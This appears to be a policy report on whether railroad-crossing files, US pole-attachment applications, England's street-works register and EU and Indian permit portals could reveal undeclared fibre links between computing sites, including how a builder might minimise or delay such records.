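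Virginia's General Assembly passed that law unanimously in 2023, after internet providers complained about high fees and long delays. It required the builder to send the railroad an application with engineering plans. The railroad then had 35 days to approve it or petition the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, which had 90 days to rule. The railroad could charge up to $2,000 per crossing and $5,000 for expenses, according to Inside Towers' *Virginia Supreme Court Sides with Norfolk Southern in Broadband Access Dispute*, although it could ask the regulator for more. It could not charge a license fee for a crossing within a public right-of-way.

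In spring 2024 Cox Communications applied to run conduit under Norfolk Southern's tracks at three places in New Kent County. The railroad did not object to the crossings but asked for more than the capped fees. Cox refused to pay and said it would build anyway. Norfolk Southern petitioned the regulator, lost without a hearing, and appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court.

The court ruled for the railroad in May 2025. In *Norfolk Southern Railway Company v. State Corporation Commission*, Justice Teresa Chafin (2025) reasoned that a cable under the tracks is a taking because it occupies the railroad's property indefinitely. Virginia's constitution allows a taking only for public use and requires the taker to prove that the use is public. Cox is a private, for-profit company, and the law did not require it to prove this. Chafin accepted that better broadband may benefit the public but held that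 a public benefit is not the same as a public use. The court ruled for CSX in a parallel case on the same day.

Inside Towers and JD Supra's *Eminent Domain 2026 Legislative Update* both describe the law as invalidated. Chafin's ruling is narrower and covers the law only as applied to a company like Cox. A public body might still be able to use the law, and perhaps so could an electric utility that builds middle-mile fiber. For-profit providers are back to negotiating with the railroad.

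The Association of American Railroads, a trade group, had also sued in federal court. In July 2025 an appeals court let it argue that federal law overrides Virginia's, but not that the state had taken property without fair payment (Cardinal News' *Federal appeals court rules that railroad industry group has standing to sue* (2025)). The association dropped the case the next month, apparently because it had got what it wanted from the state court. It kept the right to sue again, according to Cardinal News' *Railroad industry group drops lawsuit over broadband crossings in Virginia* (2025), so the courts have not yet decided whether federal law overrides the state's.

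The ruling will probably lead to fewer public records of crossings. Under the 2023 law, a railroad that objected to a builder's terms had to go to a state regulator. Now the two companies can argue in private indefinitely. The public opinion in the Cox dispute lists the company that wanted to cross, the owner of the tracks, the county, the number of crossings and the method. However, it came out about a year after the applications and does not give the number of fibers or the places the cable would connect.

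A railroad's files may also be incomplete. CSX sued Zayo for installing cable under its tracks without permission, a license fee or a safety review. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Zayo Group, LLC* (2026), a federal court in Indiana dismissed the case, ruling that CSX could not assert property rights in the ground below its tracks and had sued too late. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2026.

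The first of those grounds is close to what CSX's negotiator had said under oath years earlier. This time it counted against the railroad. If other courts agree, builders will have less reason to apply to railroads that hold only an easement. A verifier with every crossing application in a railroad's archive could then still miss some cables under its tracks.

### A large pole application, stage by stage

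The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, publishes deadlines for pole owners at each stage of a pole attachment. The FCC's *Accelerating Wireline Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2025) extended these deadlines to larger applications. The new deadlines took effect on May 7, 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for Pole Attachment Rules* (2026).

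Deadlines depend on the number of poles in the request. The table applies to utilities with at least 60,000 poles in the state. For smaller utilities, the size limits are 0.5%, 5% and 10% of their poles.

| Stage | Up to 300 poles | 301 to 3,000 poles | 3,001 to 6,000 poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before applying | None | 15 days, if the poles are for a single project | 60 days |
| Utility checks that the application is complete | 10 business days | 10 business days | 10 business days |
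| Utility surveys the poles and decides | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Utility estimates the cost | 14 days | 14 days | 29 days |
| Applicant accepts and pays | 14 days or more | 14 days or more | 14 days or more |
| Preparation of the part of the pole used for communications | 30 days | 75 days | 120 days |
| Preparation of the part used for power | 90 days | 135 days | 180 days |
| Approximate total without power work | 117 days | 192 days | 327 days |
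| Approximate total with power work | 177 days | 252 days | 387 days |

(The totals count ten business days as 14 calendar days and allow 14 days for payment. The two kinds of preparation run at the same time.)

A company that wants to hang cable on 5,000 poles, enough for about 140 miles if they stand 150 feet apart, first writes to the utility with its contact details, the area and expected route, and a construction schedule. The two sides must meet within 30 days to discuss contractors, local permits and which poles to prepare first. The company can apply on day 60.

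The utility has until about day 74 to check that the application is complete. By day 164 it must survey the poles and either grant access or refuse in writing. A refusal must include evidence that the poles lack capacity or that the cable would cause a safety, reliability or engineering problem. The utility sends a cost estimate by day 193, itemized by pole if the applicant wants. Once the applicant has paid, around day 207, the utility must immediately write to every other company whose equipment may be affected.

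Crews then do what the industry calls make-ready work, moving existing cables to make room or replacing poles that are too short or too weak. They have until day 327 to finish in the communications part of the poles and until day 387 to finish among the power lines higher up, where the utility may take another 15 days. After that, the company can attach its cable, and the FCC's timetable ends.

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pole Attachment Rules Take Effect* reported that utilities may add 45 days for surveys and 90 for make-ready on large projects. Those figures match the FCC's order if one adds them to the deadlines for small applications rather than treating them as totals. For projects of more than 6,000 poles, the utility and the applicant negotiate a schedule, though the applicant can choose 6,000 of the poles for the large-order timetable.

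An applicant can speed up the process in two ways. For simple work, it can have its own contractor survey the poles and move the existing cables, which cuts the utility's deadline for deciding on a large application from 90 days to 45. It can also split its request. The FCC acknowledges that two smaller applications a month apart would go through faster than one large one, so a builder in a hurry would split its application even if it had nothing to hide. With two batches of 2,500 poles, the last poles in the example would be ready for cable by about day 223, more than three months sooner, and the utility would get only 15 days' notice before the first application.

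The process can also take much longer. A utility may miss the make-ready deadlines for "good and sufficient cause", and although applicants can use approved contractors to take over late work, utilities told the FCC that this rarely happens. Long waits would fit the complaint about poles that Saxena reported from Virginia's broadband officials, though they were talking about publicly funded networks. If environmental reviews take days and getting access to poles takes most of a year, the letter to the pole owner could be among the earliest records of a cable that uses poles.

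### Who holds pole records and who is exempt

That early letter gives the expected route and schedule, two of the things a verifier most wants, but it goes only to the utility. Under the FCC's procedure, applications are not published or sent to the agency, which receives them when somebody complains. In early 2026, for example, an FCC ruling on how much Comcast had to pay toward replacing certain poles made public a disagreement between two companies (FCC, 2026).

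Other network companies get some of this information from make-ready notices, which describe the work planned on the poles they share with the applicant and give a date for finishing it. A company with equipment along the whole route could work out most of the new cable's path from these notices, about four months before the poles were ready under the large-order timetable. It might voluntarily tell a verifier, especially if the applicant is a competitor.

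Many pole owners are exempt from these rules. The underlying federal law excludes railroads, cooperatives (customer-owned utilities, common in rural areas) and utilities owned by the federal government or a state. The FCC also has no authority over attachments in the 23 states that regulate poles themselves, or in Washington, DC. Applications may still exist in all these cases, but their contents and timing depend on state rules or on the owner.

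The law gives a right of access only to cable television systems and telecommunications carriers. A data center company that is neither would have to negotiate for space or hire a carrier to build for it. An electricity company that puts fiber on its own poles does not have to apply to anyone.

Even without the owner's records, a verifier can photograph a new cable on utility poles from the road, or a crew moving old cables, and can follow the line to its ends. This is impossible with a cable buried beside a railway. A builder who wanted secrecy would probably bury the cable, as most long-distance builders do anyway, so pole records are likely to be more useful for the last few miles into a site than for the long middle of a route.

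### What compulsory access would add

In one case, several carriers, including AT&T and MCI, gave the US Justice Department's antitrust lawyers electronic files of their fiber routes, and the lawyers used mapping software to show where the networks overlapped. The public version of the maps, *Tab 7, Overlapping CLEC Fiber Maps*, is redacted. A verifier with the same power to obtain files could get in one request route data that would take months to assemble from county deeds and highway permits.

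Railroad contracts would add the date of the deal, the buyer's identity and possibly the size of the cable. A lease from a public landowner suggests how much detail a landlord can record. The California State Lands Commission's *Calendar Item No. C20*, from 2000, describes a crossing of the Carquinez Strait near San Francisco, apparently for Level 3. It lists a 12-inch steel casing with 20 small conduits inside, one of them holding a cable of about 108 fibers, whereas the files on Zayo's Oregon to Nevada route did not include a fiber count. A railroad negotiating a price has reason to ask for the details in the California lease, though its contract might not limit what the buyer installs later.

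A utility's file could also help in estimating capacity. Engineers normally need a new cable's diameter and weight to work out whether a pole can bear it, and an expert could use those figures to estimate the number of fibers. The survey would also show the route pole by pole.

Railroads and pole owners may not know who will use the fibers. *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Lumen, formerly CenturyLink, is laying middle-mile fiber next to strands that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have reserved. A railroad or pole owner on such a route might have only Lumen's name on file. The cloud companies' names, the number of fibers each has reserved and each connection's endpoints would be in Lumen's customer contracts.

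A verifier who could demand only one set of papers should therefore ask for the cable owner's maps and leases. But the owner may be the party under suspicion and could leave out a route. The railroad's contract and the utility's survey would then be a useful check, because others hold them and the owner would find it hard to explain a cable that appeared in those records but not in its own. This check is much weaker where one government controls the cable, the railway and the power grid, as in China.

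## England's street works register: excavation notices published as work happens

In England, a company that digs up a public road to lay cable normally has to enter the job in Street Manager, a national online service run by the Department for Transport. The government publishes part of each record, whereas American railroads and pole owners can keep their records private. Every local highway authority and utility company in England used the service in its first year, which ended in June 2021, according to the department's *Street Manager Annual Report* (2021).

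A verifier could therefore search a single database instead of writing to dozens of offices. But the records start late, because telecom companies and other utilities have a legal right to dig in English streets and the highway authority mostly decides when and how they do it. That decision takes weeks or months, whereas Zayo applied in California three years before digging began.

### Who files and what the public can see

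Utilities enter their own excavations, and highway authorities enter their road repairs. Almost every authority in England now runs a permit scheme, under which a company must have a permit before it breaks up a street. The Department for Transport's *Permit schemes* (2025), the official guidance to those authorities, lists what an application should contain:

- a description of the work and an estimate of its depth
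- the proposed dates and, preferably, the hours of work
- map references, with enough points to identify a trench
- the space the crew will take up, including room for storage and traffic
- a contact person, and plans or photographs where they would help.

Each permit application covers one street, and every street in England has a unique reference number. A long road has several numbers, which usually change at major junctions, so a cable that follows it for many miles needs a separate permit for each numbered section.

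Outsiders receive a smaller set of fields. The government page *Find and use roadworks data* (2020) asks them to register with a name, an organization, contact details and the address of a computer that can receive the data. They then get the street and its reference number, map coordinates, highway authority, organization responsible for the work, type of work, traffic arrangements, and proposed and actual start and end times. The page does not list the depth, written description or drawings. Nothing in the registration requirements would obviously stop a foreign verifier from signing up.

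The *New Roads and Street Works Act 1991* allows anyone to inspect a street works register, except for parts the government has restricted. Those parts are open only to people who have authority to work in the street or who the highway authority considers to have a sufficient interest.

### How much notice the register gives

The notice period depends mainly on how long the work will take.

| Category | Which works | When the company must apply | Authority's time to respond |
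|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 11 working days or more, or any work that needs a temporary traffic order, for example to close a road | 3 months ahead for advance authorization, then 10 working days ahead for the permit | 1 month, then 5 working days |
| Standard | 4 to 10 working days | 10 working days ahead | 5 working days |
| Minor | 3 working days or less | 3 working days ahead | 2 working days |
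| Immediate | Emergencies and urgent repairs | Within 2 hours after the work starts | 2 working days |

To get advance authorization for major works, a company provisionally books the road by giving the location, an outline of the work and likely dates, which it can change when it applies for the permit. A verifier should check whether the public feed includes these early applications, because the government's list of fields mentions only permits and "activities". If it doesn't, an outsider would have two weeks' notice of a major job instead of three months.

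The periods can also be shortened. The Department for Transport's *Street works* (2025), which sets out the rules for the software, allows a company to propose an earlier start if the company says whether the authority has approved one. Hartlepool Borough Council's *Annual permit scheme review 2025-26* reports that the council tries to grant such requests when there is room on the road, particularly for new customer connections.

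Street Manager can also hold forward plans, which give notice of major works before a company makes any application. These could be the most useful records for a verifier, but companies seldom file them. In July 2025, the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Managing the impact of street works* (2025) found that forward plans were voluntary, whereas European Union rules make network operators share some of their plans. Shropshire Council told the committee that utilities rarely used them. The committee wanted to make forward plans compulsory, but the government rejected most of its recommendations that September, according to *Transport Committee disappointed in UK Government response to streetworks report* (2025) by CIHT, the professional body for highway engineers.

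The permit process would also do little to test a cover story, because the authority does not have to ask what the cable is for. It must grant any application that meets the rules of its scheme, which are about traffic. Buckinghamshire Council's *Permit scheme for road works and street works* states that the council cannot refuse legitimate work, though it can object to the timing, location or conditions.

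### Emergency works and fines

A company can start immediate works, which are either emergency or urgent works, without a permit. Emergency works are needed to deal with a danger to people or property. Urgent works are needed to prevent or end an unplanned interruption to a service, to avoid a substantial loss to the company in connection with an existing service, or to reconnect customers when a delay would make the company liable. The company must apply for a permit within two hours of starting, or by 10 a.m. if it starts in the evening or overnight.

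A new long-distance cable does not fit any of these descriptions, which all involve danger or an existing service. A builder could still pretend to be making repairs. Tony Hemingway of Transport for Greater Manchester told the Transport Committee that "unplanned interruption" is a broad term that authorities find hard to dispute. He gave the example of a crackly phone line that a company had known about for weeks.

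Immediate permits are common enough that a few false ones could go unnoticed. The Transport Committee reported that 30.1% of street works in 2023–24 used them, up from 26.7% two years earlier. The transport minister Simon Lightwood put the share at 37.6% for 2023–24 and 38.2% for the following year, in an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Utilities* (2025). His figures are probably higher because they include highway authorities filling dangerous potholes, while the committee counted only utilities. Lightwood said the data showed no widespread misuse, and that the other main users were water companies fixing leaks and restoring connections.

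There does not appear to be a specific fine for misusing an immediate permit, since the committee asked the government to consider one. An authority could perhaps treat a false emergency as work without a permit, which is a criminal offense. The company can usually settle that offense by paying a fixed penalty, and on January 5, 2026 the government doubled the amounts. HAUC England's *Changes to Street Works Legislation from 5 January 2026* (2025), a notice from the joint committee of highway authorities and utilities, gives the new penalties:

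- £1,000 for working without a permit, or £600 if the company pays early
- £240 for breaking a permit condition, or £160 if it pays early
- £240 for reporting the start or end of work late, or £160 if it pays early.

Charges for overrunning, which can reach £10,000 a day, now also apply on weekends and public holidays. Companies already had to report starts and stops within two hours during the day, seven days a week, but until January authorities did not fine them for late notices on non-working days. The change should lead companies to report weekend digging more promptly.

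The Department for Transport's *Street works* (2024) reports on a public consultation in which supporters of higher fines argued that complying with the rules often cost more than the penalty. The new fines would still hardly deter a builder with something to hide, since Epoch AI estimates that 20 km of cable would cost more than $1 million. A builder could avoid giving advance notice by falsely claiming an emergency, but the company would still have to file a permit within hours, so the verifier would see the work while crews were digging. A series of "repairs" moving steadily along a road would also look odd.

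### A new conduit along 20 km of road

Suppose a telecom company wants to bury a conduit beside 20 km of public road between two towns. The road has 16 numbered sections. Twelve are in open country and 1.5 km long each, three are in villages and 600 meters long each, and the last is 200 meters long. Two crews start from opposite ends, and each lays 100 meters per working day.

A long section takes 15 working days, which makes it major. A village section takes six days and is standard, and the short section takes two days and is minor. The company therefore needs 12 advance authorizations and 16 permits, and the job lasts about 20 weeks.

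| Time | What the company enters in Street Manager |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks before digging | Applications for advance authorization of the first two long sections, and possibly all 12 |
| 2 weeks before digging | Permit applications for the first two sections, with firm dates and map references |
| First day | A start notice for each crew, within two hours |
| Weeks 1 to 20 | Permit applications for the other sections as they come due, and start and stop notices for each one |
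| Within 10 working days of repairing the road surface | Measurements of each trench, with coordinates for both ends |

If the company applies for all 12 authorizations together, 18 of the 20 km are on file three months before digging. It has some reason to do this because the Department for Transport tells authorities to offer discounts for permits submitted together as part of a larger project. A company that wanted to reveal as little as possible would apply for each section at the last moment. The first two records would then show two jobs at opposite ends of the road with no obvious connection, and the last long section would not appear until about five weeks after digging began, with 15 weeks of work left.

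Faster crews would shorten the warning. If they laid 150 meters a day without closing the road, they would finish each long section in ten working days. All of these sections would then count as standard works instead of major works, so the first record would appear two weeks before digging.

To put the route together, an analyst could start with the company's name and its code, which the public feed attaches to every permit. The work reference number narrows the search. It begins with two characters for the organization, followed by a number for the "workstream", a grouping that the company uses to control which of its staff and contractors can see a job. A company that gave the project its own workstream would put the same number on every permit along the route. (The rest of the reference is less helpful, because Street Manager generates it at random unless the company supplies its own.)

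The analyst would next plot the coordinates and look for neighboring sections with consecutive dates. Two crews working toward each other would leave a distinctive pattern, with one section ending as the next begins. A local broadband network would tend to spread through a town's side streets, while a long-distance cable would follow a line between towns. Because the database is national, the analyst could follow that line across county boundaries.

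Highway authorities can do this more easily. Buckinghamshire Council, for example, requires companies to cross-reference all the applications for a project and put a project reference on each. That reference is not among the public fields, but an outsider could avoid a lot of guesswork by asking the council for it.

### One route among 2.2 million jobs

The 28 applications in the example would be a tiny part of the total. Utilities and highway authorities carried out 2.2 million street and road works in England in 2022–23, or about 6,000 a day, according to Department for Transport data in the Transport Committee's report. The number of permits is probably higher, since one job can need several.

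That total combines telecoms with water, gas, electricity and road repairs, so it does not show how many ordinary cable jobs a suspicious one would have to be picked out from. Telecoms' share is almost certainly growing. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the committee that the volume of telecom street works had risen by 126% since 2018. All road and street works rose by 41.5% between 2018 and 2023. Both figures appear to be for the whole UK. Anyone who receives the public data could calculate the current telecom share by counting the jobs under each company's name.

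The committee's report also gives an average of 16.7 million "utility openings" a year on England's local roads, which cannot be right. At the report's own average of 14,787 per local authority, that would require more than 1,100 authorities, and England has about 150 that manage roads. The figure is more likely a total for the ten years the surveys covered. If so, the report's 96 openings per mile would also cover ten years, and a typical 20 km of road would see about 120 openings a year.

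Most of those would be easy to rule out because they are short, separate jobs by several different utilities. Telling one long-distance cable from another would be harder. Someone already watching that road or that company would probably find the 20 km conduit in the register, but a search of the whole country would also turn up many ordinary telecom routes.

### What the register leaves out

Permit schemes cover only roads that public authorities maintain. For a private street, a company can submit a notice for information, but it does not have to report when work starts or stops, and the highway authority does not inspect the work. A cable across farmland or beside a railway would appear in the register only where crews dug up a public road to cross it. Several short crossings in a line might suggest a route, but they would be much harder to spot than 16 adjoining sections.

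A company without a legal right to work in the street needs a separate license under section 50 of the 1991 act. Permit schemes cannot include these works, although Street Manager has a category for them. Operators of electric vehicle chargers needed section 50 licenses until recently, and *Street works permits for electric vehicle charge point operators* reports that they could take weeks or months to obtain. A data center company without this right would probably hire a telecom company, whose name would then be on the public record.

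Cables added later to the example's conduit could be missing from the register, because pulling a new cable through an existing conduit may not require a permit. The Department for Transport requires one for work that breaks up the street, needs a temporary traffic order or takes up part of a busy road at busy times. A crew that opened covers in the sidewalk of a quiet street might not need a permit.

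The public also has no right to see information in the permit register that has been certified as restricted. Under the related rules on recording where buried equipment lies, a minister can certify information as restricted for national security, and a utility can certify its own information as commercially sensitive. A state could use the security exemption to hide a link between sites, as it might for the unmarked cables that governments lay for their own agencies. Neighbors and other utilities would still see the trench, and its absence from the public record could prompt questions.

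For High Speed 2, a new railway, Street Manager automatically grants applications for street works inside the area set by the railway's act. The highway authority can acknowledge the applications but cannot refuse them or impose changes. The applications still go into the system. If Parliament passed a similar law for a cable, the authority would lose its power to delay the work, but the record would not necessarily disappear.

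Even a complete set of permits would not show what the cable is used for. The public fields omit the number of conduits or fibers, the capacity, the customer and the buildings at each end. The full record adds the trench dimensions but, as with Zayo's cable, these would not be enough to determine the capacity.

The records may also become less detailed. Telecom companies have asked for "flexi-permits", which would replace several permits with one. *Evaluation of flexi-permit trials* describes a trial with two highway authorities from February to July 2025. ISPreview (2026), a British broadband news site, reported in April that most of the feedback was positive but that the evaluation made no firm recommendation on changing the law. If one permit covered many streets, an analyst could more easily see that the work belonged to one project but would find it harder to follow the crews from street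 to street.

### The US locate request

The closest American equivalent to these permits is the locate request, for which most states require two or three working days' notice. That is roughly what England requires for a minor job and far less than it requires for a major one. In California, the excavator must submit the request at least two working days before digging, not counting the day of the request, and no more than 14 calendar days before.

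A typical request, or "ticket", has the excavator's name and contact details, the location, the type of work and the start date. Many forms also have a field for the client, which could help a verifier identify the cable's owner when a contractor does the digging. Tickets usually cover private land too, so a cable across a farm could produce a series of them even though it would be missing from Street Manager. Long jobs often produce more tickets as earlier ones expire.

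Access is the main difference. US notification centers handle tens of millions of requests a year but generally do not publish them. California's law requires its centers to keep records for at least three years and to let the excavator and member utilities inspect them, but it does not give the general public the same right. Rules on storage and access vary between states, so a verifier would need legal authority to collect tickets along an interstate route, and would have to collect them before the centers deleted them.

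## National permit portals in the European Union and India

To speed up broadband construction, the European Union and India each adopted rules in 2024 that send telecom companies' permit applications through national websites and give officials a deadline for answering them. The websites would make applications easier for a verifier to find, but quick or automatic approval would leave less time between the first record and the digging.

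### What Europe's operators have to list

The European Union's *Gigabit Infrastructure Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It replaced a 2014 directive that countries had applied inconsistently, according to the European Commission's summary of the act.

Every EU member state must have a single information point, where operators can look up infrastructure and apply for permits online. In the Czech Republic, the telecom regulator, CTU, runs it, according to its *Single information point and network deployment*. A state can divide the work among national, regional and local bodies as long as users get one national entry page, so the records may be in more than one database.

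Network operators and public bodies must use the information point to provide the route, type and current use of their existing physical infrastructure. This means things that hold cable, such as conduits, manholes and poles. Network operators include gas, electricity, water and transport companies, so a railway's conduits count too. Cables, including dark fiber, do not count. A verifier could therefore learn where a state has room to add a cable without digging, but not where it has already added one.

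Operators and public bodies must also list planned civil works, such as a trench for new conduit. Each entry needs:

- the location, with map coordinates, and the type of work
- the conduits or other infrastructure involved
- the estimated start date and duration
- the estimated date of the permit application
- a contact.

These are much like the compulsory forward plans that the Transport Committee wanted for England. An operator must enter the details of work it expects in the next six months as soon as it has them, and at least two months before it first applies for a permit. An operator that settles its plans late can list them late, so six months' notice is not guaranteed. The two-month minimum applies only to work that needs a permit. If an operator applies without having listed the work, the authority may, but need not, reject the application within 15 working days.

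These duties would probably not apply to a data center company that lays cable purely for its own use. Among telecom companies, they cover only those that provide, or are authorized to provide, public networks or facilities for those networks. The data center company would still need whatever permits national law requires.

The Act does not open these lists to the public, whereas anyone can register for England's street works data. An operator can see entries if it gives a reason and names the area where it intends to build, and should normally get an answer within 10 working days. A foreign verifier would not qualify. A friendly telecom company could make the request instead, but it would have to keep the data on existing conduits confidential and use them only to build its own network. The Act does not attach that condition to data on planned works, so the company might be freer to share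 those entries.

### Permit deadlines and missed deadlines

An authority has four months from receiving a complete application to grant or refuse a permit. In exceptional cases it can take up to four months more, or longer if another legal procedure requires it. If it misses the deadline, the operator gets the permit automatically, which is called deemed or tacit approval.

Deemed approval does not extend to rights-of-way, which authorities normally also have to grant within four months. The builder of a long cable needs the right to occupy roads or other people's land along most of the route, so a deemed permit alone often would not be enough to start digging.

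Member states can also opt out of deemed approval if operators can claim compensation for a late decision or take the case to a court or a supervising authority. An operator in such a state can ask for a meeting with the authority, which must hold it within two months.

A deemed permit is a poorer record for a verifier than an ordinary permit. The authority has to confirm it in writing only if the operator or an affected party asks, so the file might contain an application but no decision. Officials may also never have read the application closely.

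Some work, including minor repairs, limited upgrades and small construction jobs, needs no permit. Each state decides which jobs are small enough to be exempt and can require operators to give notice of the date, duration and area before they start. A verifier should check whether a state's definition would let a builder split a long trench into pieces that each need no permit.

### How far member states have got

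The permit deadlines, deemed approval and the exemptions for small jobs began to apply on November 12, 2025. Operators' new duties to put information about existing infrastructure and planned works online began on May 12, 2026, along with the right to apply for permits through the information point. Member states can give municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants up to a year longer to provide data on their existing infrastructure, so records for some rural areas may have gaps until 2027.

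In March 2026 about half of the member states had begun adopting laws or additional measures for the Act, and they differed on deemed approval, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU Gigabit Infrastructure Act* (2026). Sweden was still considering changes to its law at the start of the year (Bird & Bird's *Sweden*). The Act applies even in states without a new law, so those states are not necessarily breaking the rules, but someone still has to build the website and decide which works are exempt.

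The Commission's report on how the Act is working is not due until May 2028. For now, a verifier should not treat a missing entry as evidence that nobody is planning to dig.

### Grounds for withholding information

Several provisions allow a state or an operator to keep information back.

| Provision | What it allows | What an outsider might still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1(5) | A state keeps its general responsibility for national security, whatever else is in the Act | Nothing that the Act guarantees |
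| Article 4(1) | Refusal of a request for data on existing infrastructure, on security or secrecy grounds | That data for the area exist but are restricted |
| Article 4(6) | Removal of critical infrastructure from the duty to provide data and allow surveys | Possibly a gap in the map |
| Article 6(1) | Refusal of a request for data on planned works, on security or secrecy grounds | That data for the area exist but are restricted |
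| Article 6(2) | Exemption of whole types of planned works, including for national security | The published criteria for the exemption |

An exemption under Article 6(2) is more serious for a verifier than a refusal under Article 6(1). A refusal withholds an entry that an information point already has, whereas an exempt builder never has to make the entry.

For a private builder, business secrecy is the most useful ground for refusal. Article 6(1) allows refusal where security makes it necessary, or "for reasons of confidentiality or operating and business secrets". The necessity test seems to apply only to the security grounds. A carrier working for a cloud company could plausibly argue that disclosing the route would reveal its customer's plans. An operator whose request fails can complain to a national dispute body, which has one month to decide and must publish its decisions without the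 confidential parts.

Some organizations want to centralize less information. Netnod, a Swedish company that runs internet exchange points, warns in its *Response to the proposal on the implementation of the Gigabit Infrastructure Act* that a single national database of critical infrastructure would be a target for hostile actors. It wants the central point to hold only metadata, with operators exchanging the details directly after security vetting. A verifier with access to the central point might then learn whom to ask about a conduit, but not its route.

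*Transparency vs Security* (2026), a policy brief from the Nordic research institute Nordregio, describes a similar tension between the Act and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. It recommends clearer guidance for local authorities on following both. Where the two conflict, NIS2 takes priority under Article 1(2).

### A hypothetical link between two government sites

Suppose a member state has two computing sites 200 km apart, each just under the cap, and its defense ministry wants to connect them with a new cable.

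If the ministry hires a telecom company and claims no exemption, the company must list the work two months before applying for permits. If the authorities then take their full four months, the first record appears six months before digging. The record covers the trench, the conduits and the dates, but the Act does not require it to include the number of fibers, the customer or the purpose. A rival operator that asked about only 20 km in the middle of the route might not see either end.

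The ministry could ask for the entry to be restricted on national security grounds. Officials at the information point would still have the entry, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to read it. Other operators would learn only that some work on that road was secret. They would have to compare the refusals they received to notice that the secret stretches formed a line between two computing sites.

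Exempting the type of work would hide more, but the state would have to publish its justification and criteria. A narrow exemption for cable between government data centers would practically reveal the plan. An exemption for all networks used by defense and public administration would reveal much less, because it would also cover many ordinary projects.

The state could also rely on Article 1(5), under which the Act is "without prejudice to Member States' responsibility for safeguarding national security". This clause has no publication requirement. Someone could argue in court that the published exemptions would be pointless if a state could use the general clause at will, but construction might be finished before the court ruled.

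None of these steps removes national permit requirements. Local authorities along the route would therefore probably have applications on file, unless the state had also exempted the ministry from those requirements.

The ministry would have the least to hide if it pulled the cable through existing conduit. This adds no physical infrastructure as the Act defines it, so the job does not count as civil works and nobody has to list it. The best clue would be how full the conduits are. The Act allows states to make owners report this but does not require it.

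### India's rules and central portal

The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Right of Way) Rules, 2024* took effect in India on January 1, 2025, replacing rules from 2016. Central applications predate the 2024 rules in at least one small territory in western India. The Administration of Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu (2023) published the older *Indian Telegraph Right of Way Rules, 2016* with an order sending applications through an earlier national portal.

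In March 2025 the Department of Telecommunications named its Telecom e-Services Portal the official portal under the new rules, along with the mobile app CBuD ("Call Before u Dig"). The department's top official had told states in November 2024 that they had to follow the rules whether or not they formally adopted them. Delhi's government adopted them anyway, dropped its own 2023 policy and approved the use of the central portal, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Delhi government adopts Right of Way Rules 2024*. The government wants every application to go through the portal (Bizz Buzz's *Telecom Right of Way Rules 2024*).

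The rules define the portal as containing links to the portals of various public bodies. As in Europe, a single portal may lead to several sets of records.

An application to bury cable on public land includes the company's telecom license, details of the proposed network, the method and duration of the work, and contact names. If the company needs to survey the route first, it also requests permission for the survey through the portal, and the public body must agree within seven days. The survey request could give a verifier an earlier warning than the main application.

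The file should also show how many conduits the company will lay, because officials have to calculate the area the permission covers by multiplying the conduit's length, its diameter and the number of conduits. The public data in England do not include the number of conduits.

The public body then has 67 days to decide:

1. Within 30 days, it can ask for clarification or more documents, in a single request.
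2. If it has reasons to refuse, it must upload them within 45 days of receiving the application.
3. The company has 15 days to respond.
4. The public body has seven more days to accept or reject the application, and must record its reasons for a rejection.

If the public body does neither in time, the portal automatically generates a deemed permission and uploads it, and the public body has seven days to add the conditions. India's version of deemed approval therefore leaves a dated record every time, whereas a European authority confirms one only on request. It also covers the right-of-way itself, which Europe's does not. (These are legal limits, and a public body can approve an application much sooner.)

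### Special projects, emergencies and private land

India's central government can declare a telecom network a special project "in public interest", which gives the company permission as soon as it submits the application. The portal still produces a record, but digging can start before a verifier has time to ask questions. The government has to notify special projects, which in India normally means publishing a notice in the official gazette. The notice could alert a verifier, though the rules do not specify how much detail it must contain.

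The emergency powers are narrower. After damage to a network, its operator can put up a temporary line above ground without permission if it reports the damage through the portal, but it must repair the original network within 90 days. The central government or a state government can also order a temporary line in the public interest or for a special event. That government decides how long the line stays up, and the rules set no maximum. A government could misuse this power to connect two sites for one training run, although anyone nearby could see a cable above ground.

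Under the rules, war, riots and natural disasters can extend the time allowed for carrying out the work. Bizz Buzz instead describes the extension as more time to issue permission.

India's 2024 right-of-way rules contain no national security exemption like Europe's, and they appear to cover the central government. Lexplosion's *DoT notifies Telecommunications (Right of Way) Rules, 2024* quotes the 2023 telecom law, which includes the central government in its definition of a "facility provider", the type of body that applies for permission. Under the rules as written, a ministry laying its own cable across public land would apply through the same portal as a company. But the government also runs the portal and can create special projects, so a verifier could not treat the portal as an independent check on the government.

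Private land is a bigger gap in the records. A company needs the owner's agreement to bury cable there, but the two can decide whether to register the agreement. They have to send details to the portal for a tower or pole, but not for a buried cable. A record appears if the owner refuses and the company asks a district official to impose the right-of-way. If officials cannot deliver notice of the request to the owner, they must publish the notice in a leading newspaper.

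### What the Indian public can see

The rules give the public no right to read applications or permissions. The Department of Telecommunications' *Right of Way Permissions* page on the portal offers state orders, a help desk, and lists of the officers responsible for applications. An investigator could at least use these lists to find out whom to contact.

Property owners whose digging could damage a cable on their land must upload a notice to the portal. The operator then has seven days, or 24 hours in an emergency, to provide details of its network there through the portal. The process resembles an American locate request. Each notice covers only one property, so tracing a route this way would be slow.

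The central government has access to the most complete records. Operators must keep digital as-built records of all the underground networks they have laid under the rules, and share them on demand with a government-appointed officer. A treaty that gave inspectors the same access would help a verifier more than the right to read new applications, because the as-built records would also show the finished route.

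### Easier searches and shorter warnings

The hypothetical 200 km cable shows how much warning each system could give. Suppose 20 crews start as soon as the builder has permission, and each lays 100 meters per working day. Construction then takes about five months. In the European rows, the builder lists the work at the last permitted moment. The Indian rows leave out any survey request.

| Approval | First record before digging | First record before construction ends |
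|---|---|---|
| EU, authorities take four months | 6 months | About 11 months |
| EU, authorities take one month | 3 months | About 8 months |
| India, public bodies take 67 days | About 2 months | About 7 months |
| India, special project | None | About 5 months |

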